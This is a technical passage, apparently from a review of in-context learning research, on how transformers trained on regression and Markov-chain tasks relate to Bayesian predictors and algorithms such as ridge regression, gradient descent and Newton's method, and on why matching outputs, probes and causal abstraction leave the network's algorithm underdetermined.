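So far the experimenter has supplied the prior. The predictive Monte Carlo method of Aswadi and colleagues estimates it from the network's forecasts. For coins, the experimenter starts with an empty prompt, samples a flip from the network's forecast, adds it to the prompt and repeats this several hundred times. The fraction of ones in the sequence is one draw from the implied prior, and many such sequences give a histogram of these draws.

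The method relies on de Finetti's theorem. If the probability of a sequence never depends on the order of its flips, the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a bias from some distribution and then flipped a coin with that bias. The long-run fraction of ones reveals the bias. After one flip that lands on one, the two coin rules in the table above give almost the same probability that the next flip is also a one, 0.667 and 0.680. But in long sequences sampled from the first rule, the fraction of ones is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while in those from the second it ends near 0.2 or 0.8.

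Starting from a real prompt gives the implied posterior in the same way. Aswadi and colleagues gave a network trained on uniform coins a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, and the sampled biases closely followed the exact posterior. They also applied the method to urns, Markov chains and regression. With short lists of training tasks, the implied priors matched the lists. As the lists grew, the implied posteriors moved towards the full distribution the tasks were drawn from. In the urn task, this change appeared in the implied posterior but not in the predictions on the same 16-draw prompts, so the method can detect differences that comparing predictions misses.

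For regression, the experimenter draws new inputs, samples their labels from the network and fits a weight vector to the completed sequence by least squares. Sampling requires a network that outputs probabilities. Most of the regression networks in earlier sections output a single number, so Aswadi and colleagues trained new ones that output a probability distribution over 256 bins.

One of these networks had trained on only eight weight vectors. When its prompt came from a new vector, the implied posterior matched neither the finite-task reference nor the Gaussian one. The network may have been using some other prior, or its sampled sequences may not satisfy the theorem's condition even approximately, in which case the histogram isn't a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues did not check the condition, and they know of no practical way to do so for a trained network. The method is therefore most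 trustworthy when its result agrees with a known reference.

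## Why matching predictions do not show that the network runs the algorithm

If a network and ridge regression agree on every prompt in a test, concluding that the network runs ridge regression still requires two inferences: that they agree on all prompts, and that they therefore use the same algorithm. More testing strengthens the first inference but doesn't help with the second.

### From the tested prompts to the whole function

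Whatever prompts a test contains, some other function agrees with the reference on all of them. If $f$ is ridge regression and $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the tested prompts, all of one length and written as vectors, then

$$g(P)=f(P)+\prod_{i=1}^{n}\lVert P-P_i\rVert^2$$

equals $f$ on the tested prompts and nowhere else.

Nobody expects training to produce this function, and we can use test results to bound how often the network departs from the reference on prompts of the tested kind. If $n$ independently drawn prompts show no disagreement above some tolerance, we can be 95% confident that the network would exceed that tolerance on less than about $3/n$ of such prompts, which is 0.23% for 1,280 prompts. The bound holds whatever the network computes, but only for the distribution the prompts came from, so it is compatible with the failures on shifted prompts described earlier.

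### Three ways to compute one prediction

Even if the network's output equalled that of ridge regression on every possible prompt, we would not know which algorithm the network runs. The prompt used earlier to compare the references, with input $(1,1)$, label 2, query $(1,0)$ and $\lambda=0.25$, shows why.

One method solves for the weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25&1\\1&1.25\end{pmatrix}w=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=(0.889,\,0.889).$$

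Multiplying by the query gives a prediction of 0.889.

The dual form of ridge regression never builds a weight vector. It gives each example a coefficient and adds up the similarities between the examples and the query, weighted by those coefficients:

$$\hat y=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i^\top x_\star),\qquad \alpha=(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y .$$

With one example, $XX^\top$ is the number 2, so $\alpha=2/2.25=0.889$. The similarity between input and query is 1, so the prediction is again 0.889. The coefficient equals each of the weights on this prompt only by coincidence. For input $(2,2)$ and label 4, the coefficient is 0.485 and each weight is 0.970.

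Gradient descent on half the ridge objective repeats the update

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\big[(y-w^\top x)\,x-\lambda w\big].$$

When it starts from zero with $\eta=0.25$, its first four predictions are 0.5, 0.719, 0.814 and 0.856, and later ones approach 0.889. Each step shrinks the gap to 44% of its previous size, so after ten steps the gap is about 0.0002.

The first two methods compute the same function on every prompt, so no test of outputs can distinguish them, apart from rounding errors. Gradient descent with a fixed step size is easier to distinguish. On the prompt with input $(2,2)$ and label 4, a step size of 0.25 is too large, so the predictions are 2, −0.125, 2.13 and so on, moving further from 0.970 with each step.

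### What constructed transformers prove

Akyürek and colleagues prove, by constructing suitable weights, that transformers can run such algorithms. They first show that one layer can copy numbers between positions, multiply matrices, divide, or apply a linear map with an offset. They then chain these operations to perform either a gradient step on one example or a Sherman–Morrison update, which revises an inverse matrix to include one more example. Each takes a constant number of layers, and the internal vectors must have size proportional to $d$ for the gradient step and $d^2$ for the matrix update.

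These constructions show that a network with fixed weights can run a regression algorithm, but not which algorithm a trained network runs. Akyürek and colleagues say that their bounds concern what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Constructions exist for both algorithms, so their existence isn't evidence for one over the other. The training loss can't distinguish the algorithms either, because it depends only on predictions and is therefore equal for any two sets of weights that compute the same function. If training tends to produce one of these sets, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as the starting weights, the path of training or a penalty on large weights.

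Bai and colleagues give an explicit error bound for a stack of gradient steps. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction, their construction needs

$$L=\left\lceil 2\kappa\log\frac{B_xB_w}{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil+1$$

layers. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the ridge objective, $B_x$ bounds the length of the inputs, and $B_w$ is at least twice the length of the ridge weight vector. For the worked prompt, $\kappa=9$, and an accuracy of 0.01 takes 95 layers even with the tightest bounds. Six steps of size 0.25 would actually be enough. The formula is so generous because it has to cover every context within the bounds, including much harder ones. It would therefore be a mistake to read 95 as the number of layers the task requires. Their results on training concern how many training prompts are enough, and leave open which algorithm the trained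 weights carry out.

### When behaviour carries no evidence

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, put the limits of behavioural testing into a formula. Take a claim about how a system works, and consider all the mechanisms for which it is false. $D^*$ is the average information per trial that separates the real system from the closest of these, under the best choice of trials. A test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

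$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For $\alpha=0.05$ the numerator is about 3. If $D^*=0$, more trials do not help, however many there are. The two exact forms of ridge regression are such a case, because their outputs are equal on every prompt. A million prompts would provide no more evidence between them than one.

The paper's example compares two small random systems, a recurrent network whose four units feed back into each other and a chain that passes a signal forwards. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output two updates later gets exactly the same probabilities from both. But integrated information, which measures how much causal structure a system loses when cut into parts, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four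 units gives the same odds after about four.

The equality holds only at that delay, and He and colleagues note that a different recording or an intervention breaks every equivalence they constructed. Their theorem still allows behaviour to reveal something about mechanism. For instance, gradient descent with a fixed step size is recognisable from its predictions on large inputs.

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contains an odd number of ones so far. All reached 100% accuracy. To find where a network stores its running answer, they replaced the activations of some units with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output followed the replacement. The smallest set for which it did so more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. There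 are only 64 possible sequences, so gaps in the test don't explain the variation.

However, networks that store an answer in different numbers of units can still run the same algorithm. All 30 networks might flip a stored bit whenever they read a one, with some spreading that bit over more units. Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal output, because these networks produce probabilities, and two networks can favor the right answer with different confidence. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy doesn't determine a network's internal arrangement, but it doesn't establish that any two of the networks use different algorithms.

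Differences between circuits, meaning subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour, can come from the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a sequence. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but the connections specific to one frequency group generally helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also found different circuits. The study did not look for finer differences inside individual components.

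Networks built to run known algorithms give stronger evidence that several algorithms can solve the same task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each procedure into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish the procedures. A
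 score based on the similarity of internal states, where 1 means that the states cannot be used to tell two procedures apart, averaged 0.43 between sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

A precise definition has to mention what happens when someone interferes with the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network $\mathcal L$ and the algorithm $\mathcal H$ as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each from others. A map $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates each intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if

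$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for all the interventions that the maps cover. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

This definition distinguishes the two exact forms of ridge regression. Suppose a second prompt has input $(2,0)$, label 4.25 and query $(0,1)$, giving a weight vector of $(2,0)$, a dual coefficient of 1 and a prediction of 0. We then rerun the first prompt, replacing one internal quantity with its value from the second.

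| Quantity moved from the second prompt into the first | Prediction on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.889 |
| Weight vector | 2 |
| Dual coefficient | 1 |
| Dual coefficient and stored input | 2 |

If a network stores a weight vector, replacing it should give 2, which is not the answer to either original prompt. If it stores a dual coefficient, replacing that alone should give 1. The two methods always give the same answer on an unaltered prompt, but they should give different answers after these replacements.

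In the last row, the coefficient and the stored input move together, and the dual method also gives 2, just as if it had a weight vector. Multiplying the two quantities produces such a vector, because $0.889\times(1,1)$ is $(0.889,0.889)$. The dual method therefore counts as containing a weight vector if the map from its stored quantities may multiply them, but not if the map must be linear.

Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps between network and algorithm, and the choice of class matters a great deal. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store,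 John gave a drink to" with the right name. Even so, replacing internal states using these maps had the effect the algorithm predicted in 100% of cases. A sufficiently flexible map can do the algorithm's computation itself, so its success is little evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps, but a linear map can still pick out directions that the model hardly needs. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the carried digit in a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The sum $27+64=91$ needs a carry and $18+11=29$ does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change 91 to 81. The paper found a linear map under which such replacements worked. But removing the map's two directions from the model's internal state only lowered accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random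 directions left it at about 99.1%.

According to the paper, the map had joined two directions that the model does not normally connect. One separates sums with a carry from sums without, and the other changes the answer by ten. The replacement used the first direction to push the state along the second. The small drop in accuracy fits this explanation well but isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

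A useful definition of implementation for a regression network therefore requires more than successful replacements of its states. The map between those states and the algorithm's variables should come from a restricted class chosen beforehand. Replacing the states should have the effects the algorithm predicts, on prompts that were not used to find the map. The network should also rely on those states when it runs without intervention. Readable weight vectors or suggestive weight matrices, which the next section examines, meet only part of this standard.

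### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even a complete search inside a tiny network may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units in each of these could be read as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with the activations, which gives about 45,500 readings in all.

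The ambiguity remained when the search started from the algorithm. Two algorithms built XOR from simpler gates in different ways, and each was tested by searching the network for units whose replacement had the predicted effects. Both passed perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total. In a larger set of trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one such mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as expected if it has less spare capacity, but did not remove the ambiguity.

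Part of the ambiguity comes from lenient criteria, which counted a subnetwork as an explanation if it worked alone, even if the full network also relied on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. This rule would probably eliminate many of the 45,500 candidates, though they did not test how many.

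### How far the replies go

One reply is that most users don't need to know which algorithm the network runs. If its predictions match those of ridge regression on ordinary prompts, users can predict its answers there with ridge regression, whatever method it uses. Feder and Urbanke showed that a Bayesian reference can even predict a network's mistakes. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view, which holds that an explanation only has to support prediction or control. The view is hard to fault when the network and the kind of prompt are fixed.

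Geiger and colleagues point out that people usually also want to know how a system will handle new kinds of input and what further training will do to it. Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same further training, since each update depends on the internal weights. Removing a layer could also damage one and spare the other. Knowing only which function the networks compute is not enough to predict either effect.

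A network's size also rules out some algorithms. The single linear-attention layer that Lu and colleagues analysed computes its prediction from a few sums over the examples, so it can't run ridge regression in any form. This is one reason results about single layers are much more conclusive than results about deep networks.

With more layers, a network's predictions rule out less. A four-layer network that takes one gradient step of size 0.25 per layer would predict 0.856 on the worked prompt, so a prediction of 0.889 rules out that exact procedure. It doesn't rule out gradient descent in general, because a single step of size 0.444 gives 0.889. Excluding an algorithm requires proof that no network of the given size can run it, whereas constructions like those of Akyürek and colleagues and Bai and colleagues only show what size is enough. In the XOR study, limiting formulas to the network's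 depth of three still left 56 candidates.

Simplicity is the remaining possible criterion for choosing between algorithms. Geiger and colleagues think that simple algorithms may well predict a network's behaviour on new inputs better, partly because neural networks seem biased towards solutions with short descriptions. That is a sensible reason to test a simple account first. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

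In regression, it isn't clear which account is simpler. Solving for the regression weights means inverting a $d\times d$ matrix, while the dual form inverts a $k\times k$ matrix for $k$ examples. In 20 dimensions, the dual form is the smaller calculation with five examples and the larger one with 40. If we always chose the smaller calculation, we would attribute different algorithms to the network depending on the length of the prompt, even though the network's weights don't change. A procedure that takes one line of code may also be awkward for a transformer, which has no built-in operation for inverting a matrix but computes similarities between inputs in every attention layer.

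## Looking for the algorithm inside the network

Evidence about which algorithm a network uses is strongest for the smallest networks, where researchers can establish mathematically what the trained weights do. For deeper networks, researchers compare successive layers with the steps of a known algorithm, or try to decode the algorithm's intermediate quantities from the network's internal states.

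### One attention layer as one gradient step

A linear-attention layer omits softmax, the step that turns match scores into weights that sum to one. Write each example as a single vector $v_i=(x_i,y_i)$ and the query as $v_\star=(x_\star,0)$. The layer's output at the query is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(W_Vv_i)\,\big(v_i^\top W_K^\top W_Qv_\star\big).$$

The second factor is a number that measures how well example $i$ matches the query, and the first is the vector which that example contributes. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2024), in *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, give weights that turn this sum into a gradient step, following a construction by von Oswald and colleagues. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the input and erase the label, so the match is $x_i^\top x_\star$. $W_V$ erases the input and multiplies the label by $\eta/k$. The label slot of the output then contains

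$$\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}y_i\,(x_i^\top x_\star),$$

which is the prediction after one gradient step of size $\eta$ from zero. On the earlier worked prompt, with input $(1,1)$, label 2, query $(1,0)$ and $\eta=0.25$, the match is 1 and the output is 0.5.

There are two ways to compute this sum. The first adds up the vectors $y_ix_i$ to get a weight vector, then multiplies it by the query. The second multiplies each label $y_i$ by the similarity between $x_i$ and the query, then adds up the results. Without softmax the two always give the same answer, and the order in which the software multiplies the matrices determines which one the computer follows. So even in this simplest case, we can't tell from the trained weights whether the layer forms a weight vector.

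### What training finds in a single layer

Mahankali and colleagues prove that the gradient step also minimises the training loss when the inputs and task vectors are standard normal. Since excess risk in a matched test is a distance from the optimum, minimising the loss means bringing the layer's implied weight vector as close as possible to that of ridge regression. The layer cannot invert a matrix, so the two never coincide. Of all the rules the layer can express, a multiple of $X^\top y$ comes closest, and the best multiple is

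$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat w_{\text{ridge}}^\top X^\top y\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{k+d+1+\lambda}.$$

This is the best step size given earlier, divided by $k$. When a random neural network generates the training labels, the optimum is still one gradient step on a linear model. The architecture evidently influences the learned rule more than the labels do.

Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others change the rule. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that the best layer then multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix, called a preconditioner. In a direction where the inputs have variance $a_i$, the multiplier for noiseless labels is

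$$\frac{1}{\left(1+\frac1k\right)a_i+\frac1k\sum_j a_j}.$$

Suppose two-dimensional inputs have variances 100 and 1, and the context contains ten examples. The layer's estimate averages 83% of the true weight in the first direction and 9% in the second. Both figures approach 100% when the contexts in training and testing contain far more examples.

A minimum of the loss is only relevant if training reaches it, which is uncertain because the loss isn't convex. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that it does for suitable starting weights, unlimited training prompts and infinitesimally small training steps. After training on contexts of $N$ examples, the layer's prediction from $M$ examples is

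$$\hat y=x_\star^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_ix_i\right),\qquad \Gamma=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\,I,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the training inputs. The matrix $\Gamma$ stays fixed after training, so the formula also predicts how the layer will fail. With standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions and $N=40$, the prediction approaches $40/61$, or 66%, of the correct answer as $M$ grows. More test examples cannot correct this, because the layer learned a step size suited to 40.

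Changing the size of the inputs causes larger errors. If both training and test contexts are long and the test inputs are $c$ times as large as in training, the prediction is $c^2$ times the correct answer. Tripling the inputs makes it nine times too large, so the squared error is 64 times the variance of the labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that least squares would still be exact. The deep network of Garg and colleagues also did worse on tripled inputs, but its error stayed below the variance of the labels, so it can't be taking a single step of this kind.

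Training on a different input covariance for each prompt doesn't solve the problem for a single layer, because it still has only one fixed preconditioner. If the input variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, its average prediction on long contexts is a third of the correct answer. Deep softmax transformers did much better after this training, but they still didn't match least squares when Zhang and colleagues made the test variances nine times as large.

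As the first section described, von Oswald and colleagues found experimentally that their trained layer's predictions matched those of a gradient step, and that blending its weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. Two layers can make the same predictions without blending successfully. For example, reversing the signs of both $W_V$ and $W_K$ doesn't change any prediction, but an equal blend of the original and reversed weights outputs zero on every prompt. The successful blend therefore shows that the trained and constructed layers have similar weights as well as similar outputs.

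This result is partly to be expected, because a linear attention layer can compute little other than sums of this form. Softmax attention can compute more, and in the same study a single softmax layer matched a gradient step less closely.

### Several linear layers

Stacked layers can take successive gradient steps without storing a weight vector. Ahn and colleagues restrict the weights so that each layer changes only the label slots. The first layer subtracts the current prediction for each example from its label, leaving the residual, and later layers do the same with the residuals. The query's slot starts at zero and accumulates the negative of the prediction. On the worked prompt with a step of 0.25, the example's label slot goes from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25 over successive layers, while the query's slot goes from 0 to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875. The least-squares answer is 1, so the query's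 slot is approaching −1.

The theory is less complete here than for one layer. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues find the best weights only under this restriction and a further symmetry condition. For more layers, they prove that weights implementing certain gradient methods are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. These points may not be minima, but the loss at them was close to zero in the three-layer experiments.

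The deeper linear networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained matched a variant of gradient descent they call GD++, rather than plain gradient descent. Each layer of GD++ takes a gradient step and also multiplies every input by $I-\gamma X^\top X$. If $X^\top X$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, then $\gamma=0.5$ changes them to 0.25 and 0.19. One step size then works well in both directions, so later gradient steps make faster progress.

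A match with GD++ is weaker evidence than a match with an algorithm chosen in advance, because GD++ was introduced after the first candidate failed and has a parameter to tune. Ahn and colleagues make the match more credible by deriving GD++ as a critical point of the training loss when the layers can also change the inputs. It also makes sense that single layers match plain gradient descent, since changing the inputs has no effect until another layer uses the changed inputs.

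These results don't support the popular claim that large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. The experiments use small networks trained specifically on regression, and the clearest results depend on removing softmax. It is also unclear what loss a language model would be minimising when it completes a list of countries and capitals.

### A network that may divide

Solving for the least-squares line directly requires division. With one input variable and an intercept, the prediction is

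$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(x_\star-\bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the context inputs and $C$ their covariance with the labels. Linear attention only multiplies and adds. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, therefore uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

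The first layer of the construction subtracts the context averages from the inputs and labels. The second layer builds a vector with entries $V$, $\varepsilon C(x_\star-\bar x)$, $-\varepsilon C(x_\star-\bar x)$ and $-V$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The standard deviation of these entries is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so normalisation turns the second entry into a constant times $\frac CV(x_\star-\bar x)$. Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) presented an approximate version a few months earlier, in which the query interferes slightly with the context averages. The later construction prevents this with a mask.

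To test whether training leads to this solution, Hagiwara trained ten two-layer networks on contexts of 50 examples. The training target was the least-squares answer, and an L1 penalty pushed unnecessary output weights towards zero. If a network divides as the construction does, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should correlate strongly with $1/V$. The correlation was above 0.9 in two networks and between 0.22 and 0.82 in the other eight.

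A rule that treated $V$ as 1 would have a squared error of about 0.04 on these prompts. Nine of the ten networks had errors of about 0.0003 or less, so they must correct for $V$ somehow. Seven of those nine were among the eight with the lower correlations, and one network with a correlation of 0.35 was slightly more accurate than one with 0.99. Networks trained in the same way on the same task therefore seem to compute the same answer in different ways.

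Hagiwara analysed one of the two high-correlation networks in detail. Its output was almost exactly the least-squares formula, which it was trained to produce, but its internal computation differed from the construction. Two parts of the network contributed terms such as $\bar y/V$ with coefficients of 0.72 and −0.72, which cancelled in the output. Hagiwara attributes this difference to the fact that many sets of weights can produce the same output. The correlation makes it plausible that this network uses normalisation to divide, but a stronger test would change the normalisation factor and check whether the slope of the predicted line changed in proportion.

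### Reading a prediction from every layer

In a 12-layer softmax transformer, the weights are too complicated to analyse in this way. Fu and colleagues instead asked what each layer would predict if the network stopped there, and compared the sequence of predictions with the steps of two algorithms. Newton's method, in the form they use, improves an estimate $M_j$ of the inverse of $S=X^\top X$:

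$$M_{j+1}=2M_j-M_jSM_j,\qquad \hat w_j=M_jX^\top y.$$

Suppose $S$ is a single number and $M_j$ falls short of $1/S$ by a fraction $e$. Substituting $M_j=(1-e)/S$ gives $M_{j+1}=(1-e^2)/S$, so each iteration squares the relative error. A gradient step instead multiplies the error by a constant. On the worked prompt, where both methods approach the least-squares answer of 1, a step size of 0.25 makes that constant 0.5.

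| Updates after the first estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.9961 |
| 4 | 0.9688 | 0.99998 |

If Newton's method starts from $M_0=\eta I$, its estimate after $j$ iterations is exactly that of gradient descent after $2^j$ steps. The two methods then can't be distinguished by a single prediction, so the evidence has to come from how far each layer advances along the sequence of gradient descent estimates. Fu and colleagues start Newton's method from a multiple of $S$ instead, so the correspondence is only approximate in their experiments.

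They trained the network as Garg and colleagues did, in 20 dimensions with up to 40 examples. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the last, while the number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth. They then made the variance of the inputs 100 times as large in half of the directions, choosing new directions for every prompt. The network's output still matched 21 Newton iterations, but gradient descent now needed 2,000 steps to match it. A fixed preconditioner like the one in the single-layer theorems cannot explain this result, because no single matrix suits all the prompts.

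This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but much weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. The layers also advanced at a steady rate when compared with BFGS, a different algorithm that builds up an estimate of the curvature, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They note that a variant of gradient descent can reach such speeds by approximating the inverse implicitly. The trained network isn't running their own construction, which needs $k+8$ layers for $k$ Newton iterations and so would manage only four iterations in 12 layers, while the trained network matches 21.

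The way Fu and colleagues obtained the predictions weakens the inference further. The network's original readout, the linear map from internal state to prediction, works only on the last layer, so they trained a new one for each layer and kept everything else fixed. This training finds the best linear prediction available from a layer's state, even if no later layer uses that prediction.

A trained readout can also do part of the computation itself. Suppose a network takes two gradient steps on the worked prompt and stores both predictions, 0.5 and 0.75. A readout that doubles the second and subtracts the first outputs exactly 1, so the network appears to have solved the problem in two steps. This shortcut works for only one curvature, but a trained readout could still make gradient descent look faster than it is across many prompts.

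Another of their comparisons suggests that this cannot explain the whole effect. The conjugate gradient method also converged more slowly than the transformer, even though it combines successive gradients in a nearly optimal way for each prompt, which a fixed readout cannot do. The rapid improvement therefore probably reflects computation in the layers.

It is uncertain whether a middle layer holds an estimate that the next layer refines. An experimenter who could locate the estimate of the inverse might test this by disturbing it and measuring the error in later layers. A Newton iteration squares the relative error, so an error of 0.1 should shrink to 0.01 and an error of 0.2 to 0.04. Doubling the disturbance would therefore quadruple the remaining error under Newton's method, but only double it under gradient steps.

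### Decoding the intermediate quantities

A probe is a small model trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal states while the network's weights stay fixed. Akyürek and colleagues trained probes to recover the moment vector $X^\top y$ and the minimum-norm least-squares weight vector from a network for four-dimensional regression. Each probe takes a weighted average of the states at different positions in the prompt and passes it through either a linear map or a small two-layer network.

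Probes could read the moment vector from around layer 7 and the weight vector from around layer 12, the order in which most regression methods would compute them. The probes relied mainly on the state at the most recent label, or on all later labels once four examples had determined the weights. Probes applied to the raw inputs did badly, so the network was doing at least some of the computation.

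As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another network on prompts that all used the same weight vector, which made learning from the context unnecessary. Probes recovered the moments significantly less well from that network. The control is less useful for the weight vector, because after four examples the probe's correct answer is the same on every prompt, so the probe can memorise it.

The two-layer probes outperformed the linear ones, which suggests that the network encodes both quantities nonlinearly. The constructions by Akyürek and colleagues store them linearly, so the network differs from those constructions at least in how it stores the quantities. The result is also harder to interpret because a nonlinear probe, like the flexible maps in the previous section, could do some of the computation itself. For example, it could combine the coefficients and inputs of the dual form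 into a weight vector that the network never forms.

Even perfect decoding would not show that the network uses what the probe finds, because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses. The two targets also fit too many algorithms. Solving the equations directly and using Newton's method both involve $X^\top y$ and end with a weight vector. The residuals, or the successive estimates of $S^{-1}$, would be better targets because they occur in only some algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues call the probing evidence preliminary.

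Changing a decoded quantity would be more informative, provided each algorithm predicts a definite effect. Suppose the context inputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with labels 2 and 1, and the query is $(1,1)$. Then $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the moment vector $X^\top y$ is $(4,1)$. The table shows how much the prediction should change if an experimenter alters only the stored moment vector.

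| New moment vector | Change under least squares | Change under one gradient step, multiplier 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| (4, 5) | +4 | +1 |

If an edit changes the prediction, the network uses the edited state, but only the pattern of changes can favour one algorithm over another. The first edit here doesn't distinguish between the candidate algorithms. Another test is to check when the computation happens. If layers 7 to 12 compute the weight vector from the moments, editing the moments at layer 7 should change the weight vector decoded at layer 12 by the predicted amount. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect.

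The nonlinear encoding makes such edits difficult because many states may decode to the same moment vector, and the probe doesn't determine which one to insert. Copying a state from another prompt avoids this problem but may also copy other information.

### Different mechanisms for different Bayesian predictors

Gibson and colleagues ran a replacement experiment of this kind on sequences, using their two-layer transformers trained on a fixed list of ten-state Markov chains. These networks behave like different reference predictors depending on the length of the list and the amount of training. Gibson and colleagues traced the connections behind each behaviour by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the output changed.

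| Behaviour | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Predict from how often each state has occurred | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feed-forward network converts the average into a forecast |
| Use those frequencies to identify a training chain | The same average, combined with the current state to retrieve a memorised transition |
| Predict from the transitions observed so far | The first attention layer records which state came before each one, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed |
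| Use the transitions to identify a training chain | The first layer encodes pairs of neighbouring states, the second averages these codes over the sequence, and a feed-forward network combines the average with the current state |

Gibson and colleagues call the average in the last row a task vector. They replaced the task vector of a sequence from one chain with that of a sequence from another. Suppose chain A usually moves from state 3 to state 5, chain B usually moves from 3 to 7, and the sequence from A ends in state 3. With B's task vector inserted, the network should predict 7. The networks did predict according to the transition probabilities of the chain that supplied the vector. The task vector therefore determines which chain the network assumes, while the current state reaches the output by another path.

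This fits the finite-task Bayes predictor well. The log-likelihood of a chain is a sum over pairs of neighbouring states, so an average of pair codes can encode the evidence for every chain on the list. Results from a linear decoder also indicated that task vectors represent the posterior over chains more than they represent the raw transition counts.

However, if the forecast depends only on the current state and this average, as in their formula, it can't match Bayes' rule exactly at every length. Two sequences with the same proportions of each pair but different lengths would get the same forecast, whereas Bayes' rule would give a more certain forecast after the longer one.

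Gibson and colleagues also changed how quickly each mechanism developed during training. The mechanism that predicts from observed transitions normally dominates once the list contains more than about 94 chains. Slowing its development roughly doubled this threshold, even with the same architecture and chains. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity directly raised the threshold about tenfold. The algorithm a network ends up with therefore depends partly on which one develops first.

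Even in this small task, a network's predictions don't always reveal which circuit produced them. Trained networks use the averaging circuit to recognise memorised chains. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues found that this circuit can also predict new chains optimally if the architecture is suitable. Its predictions would then match those of the circuit that looks up earlier occurrences of the current state.
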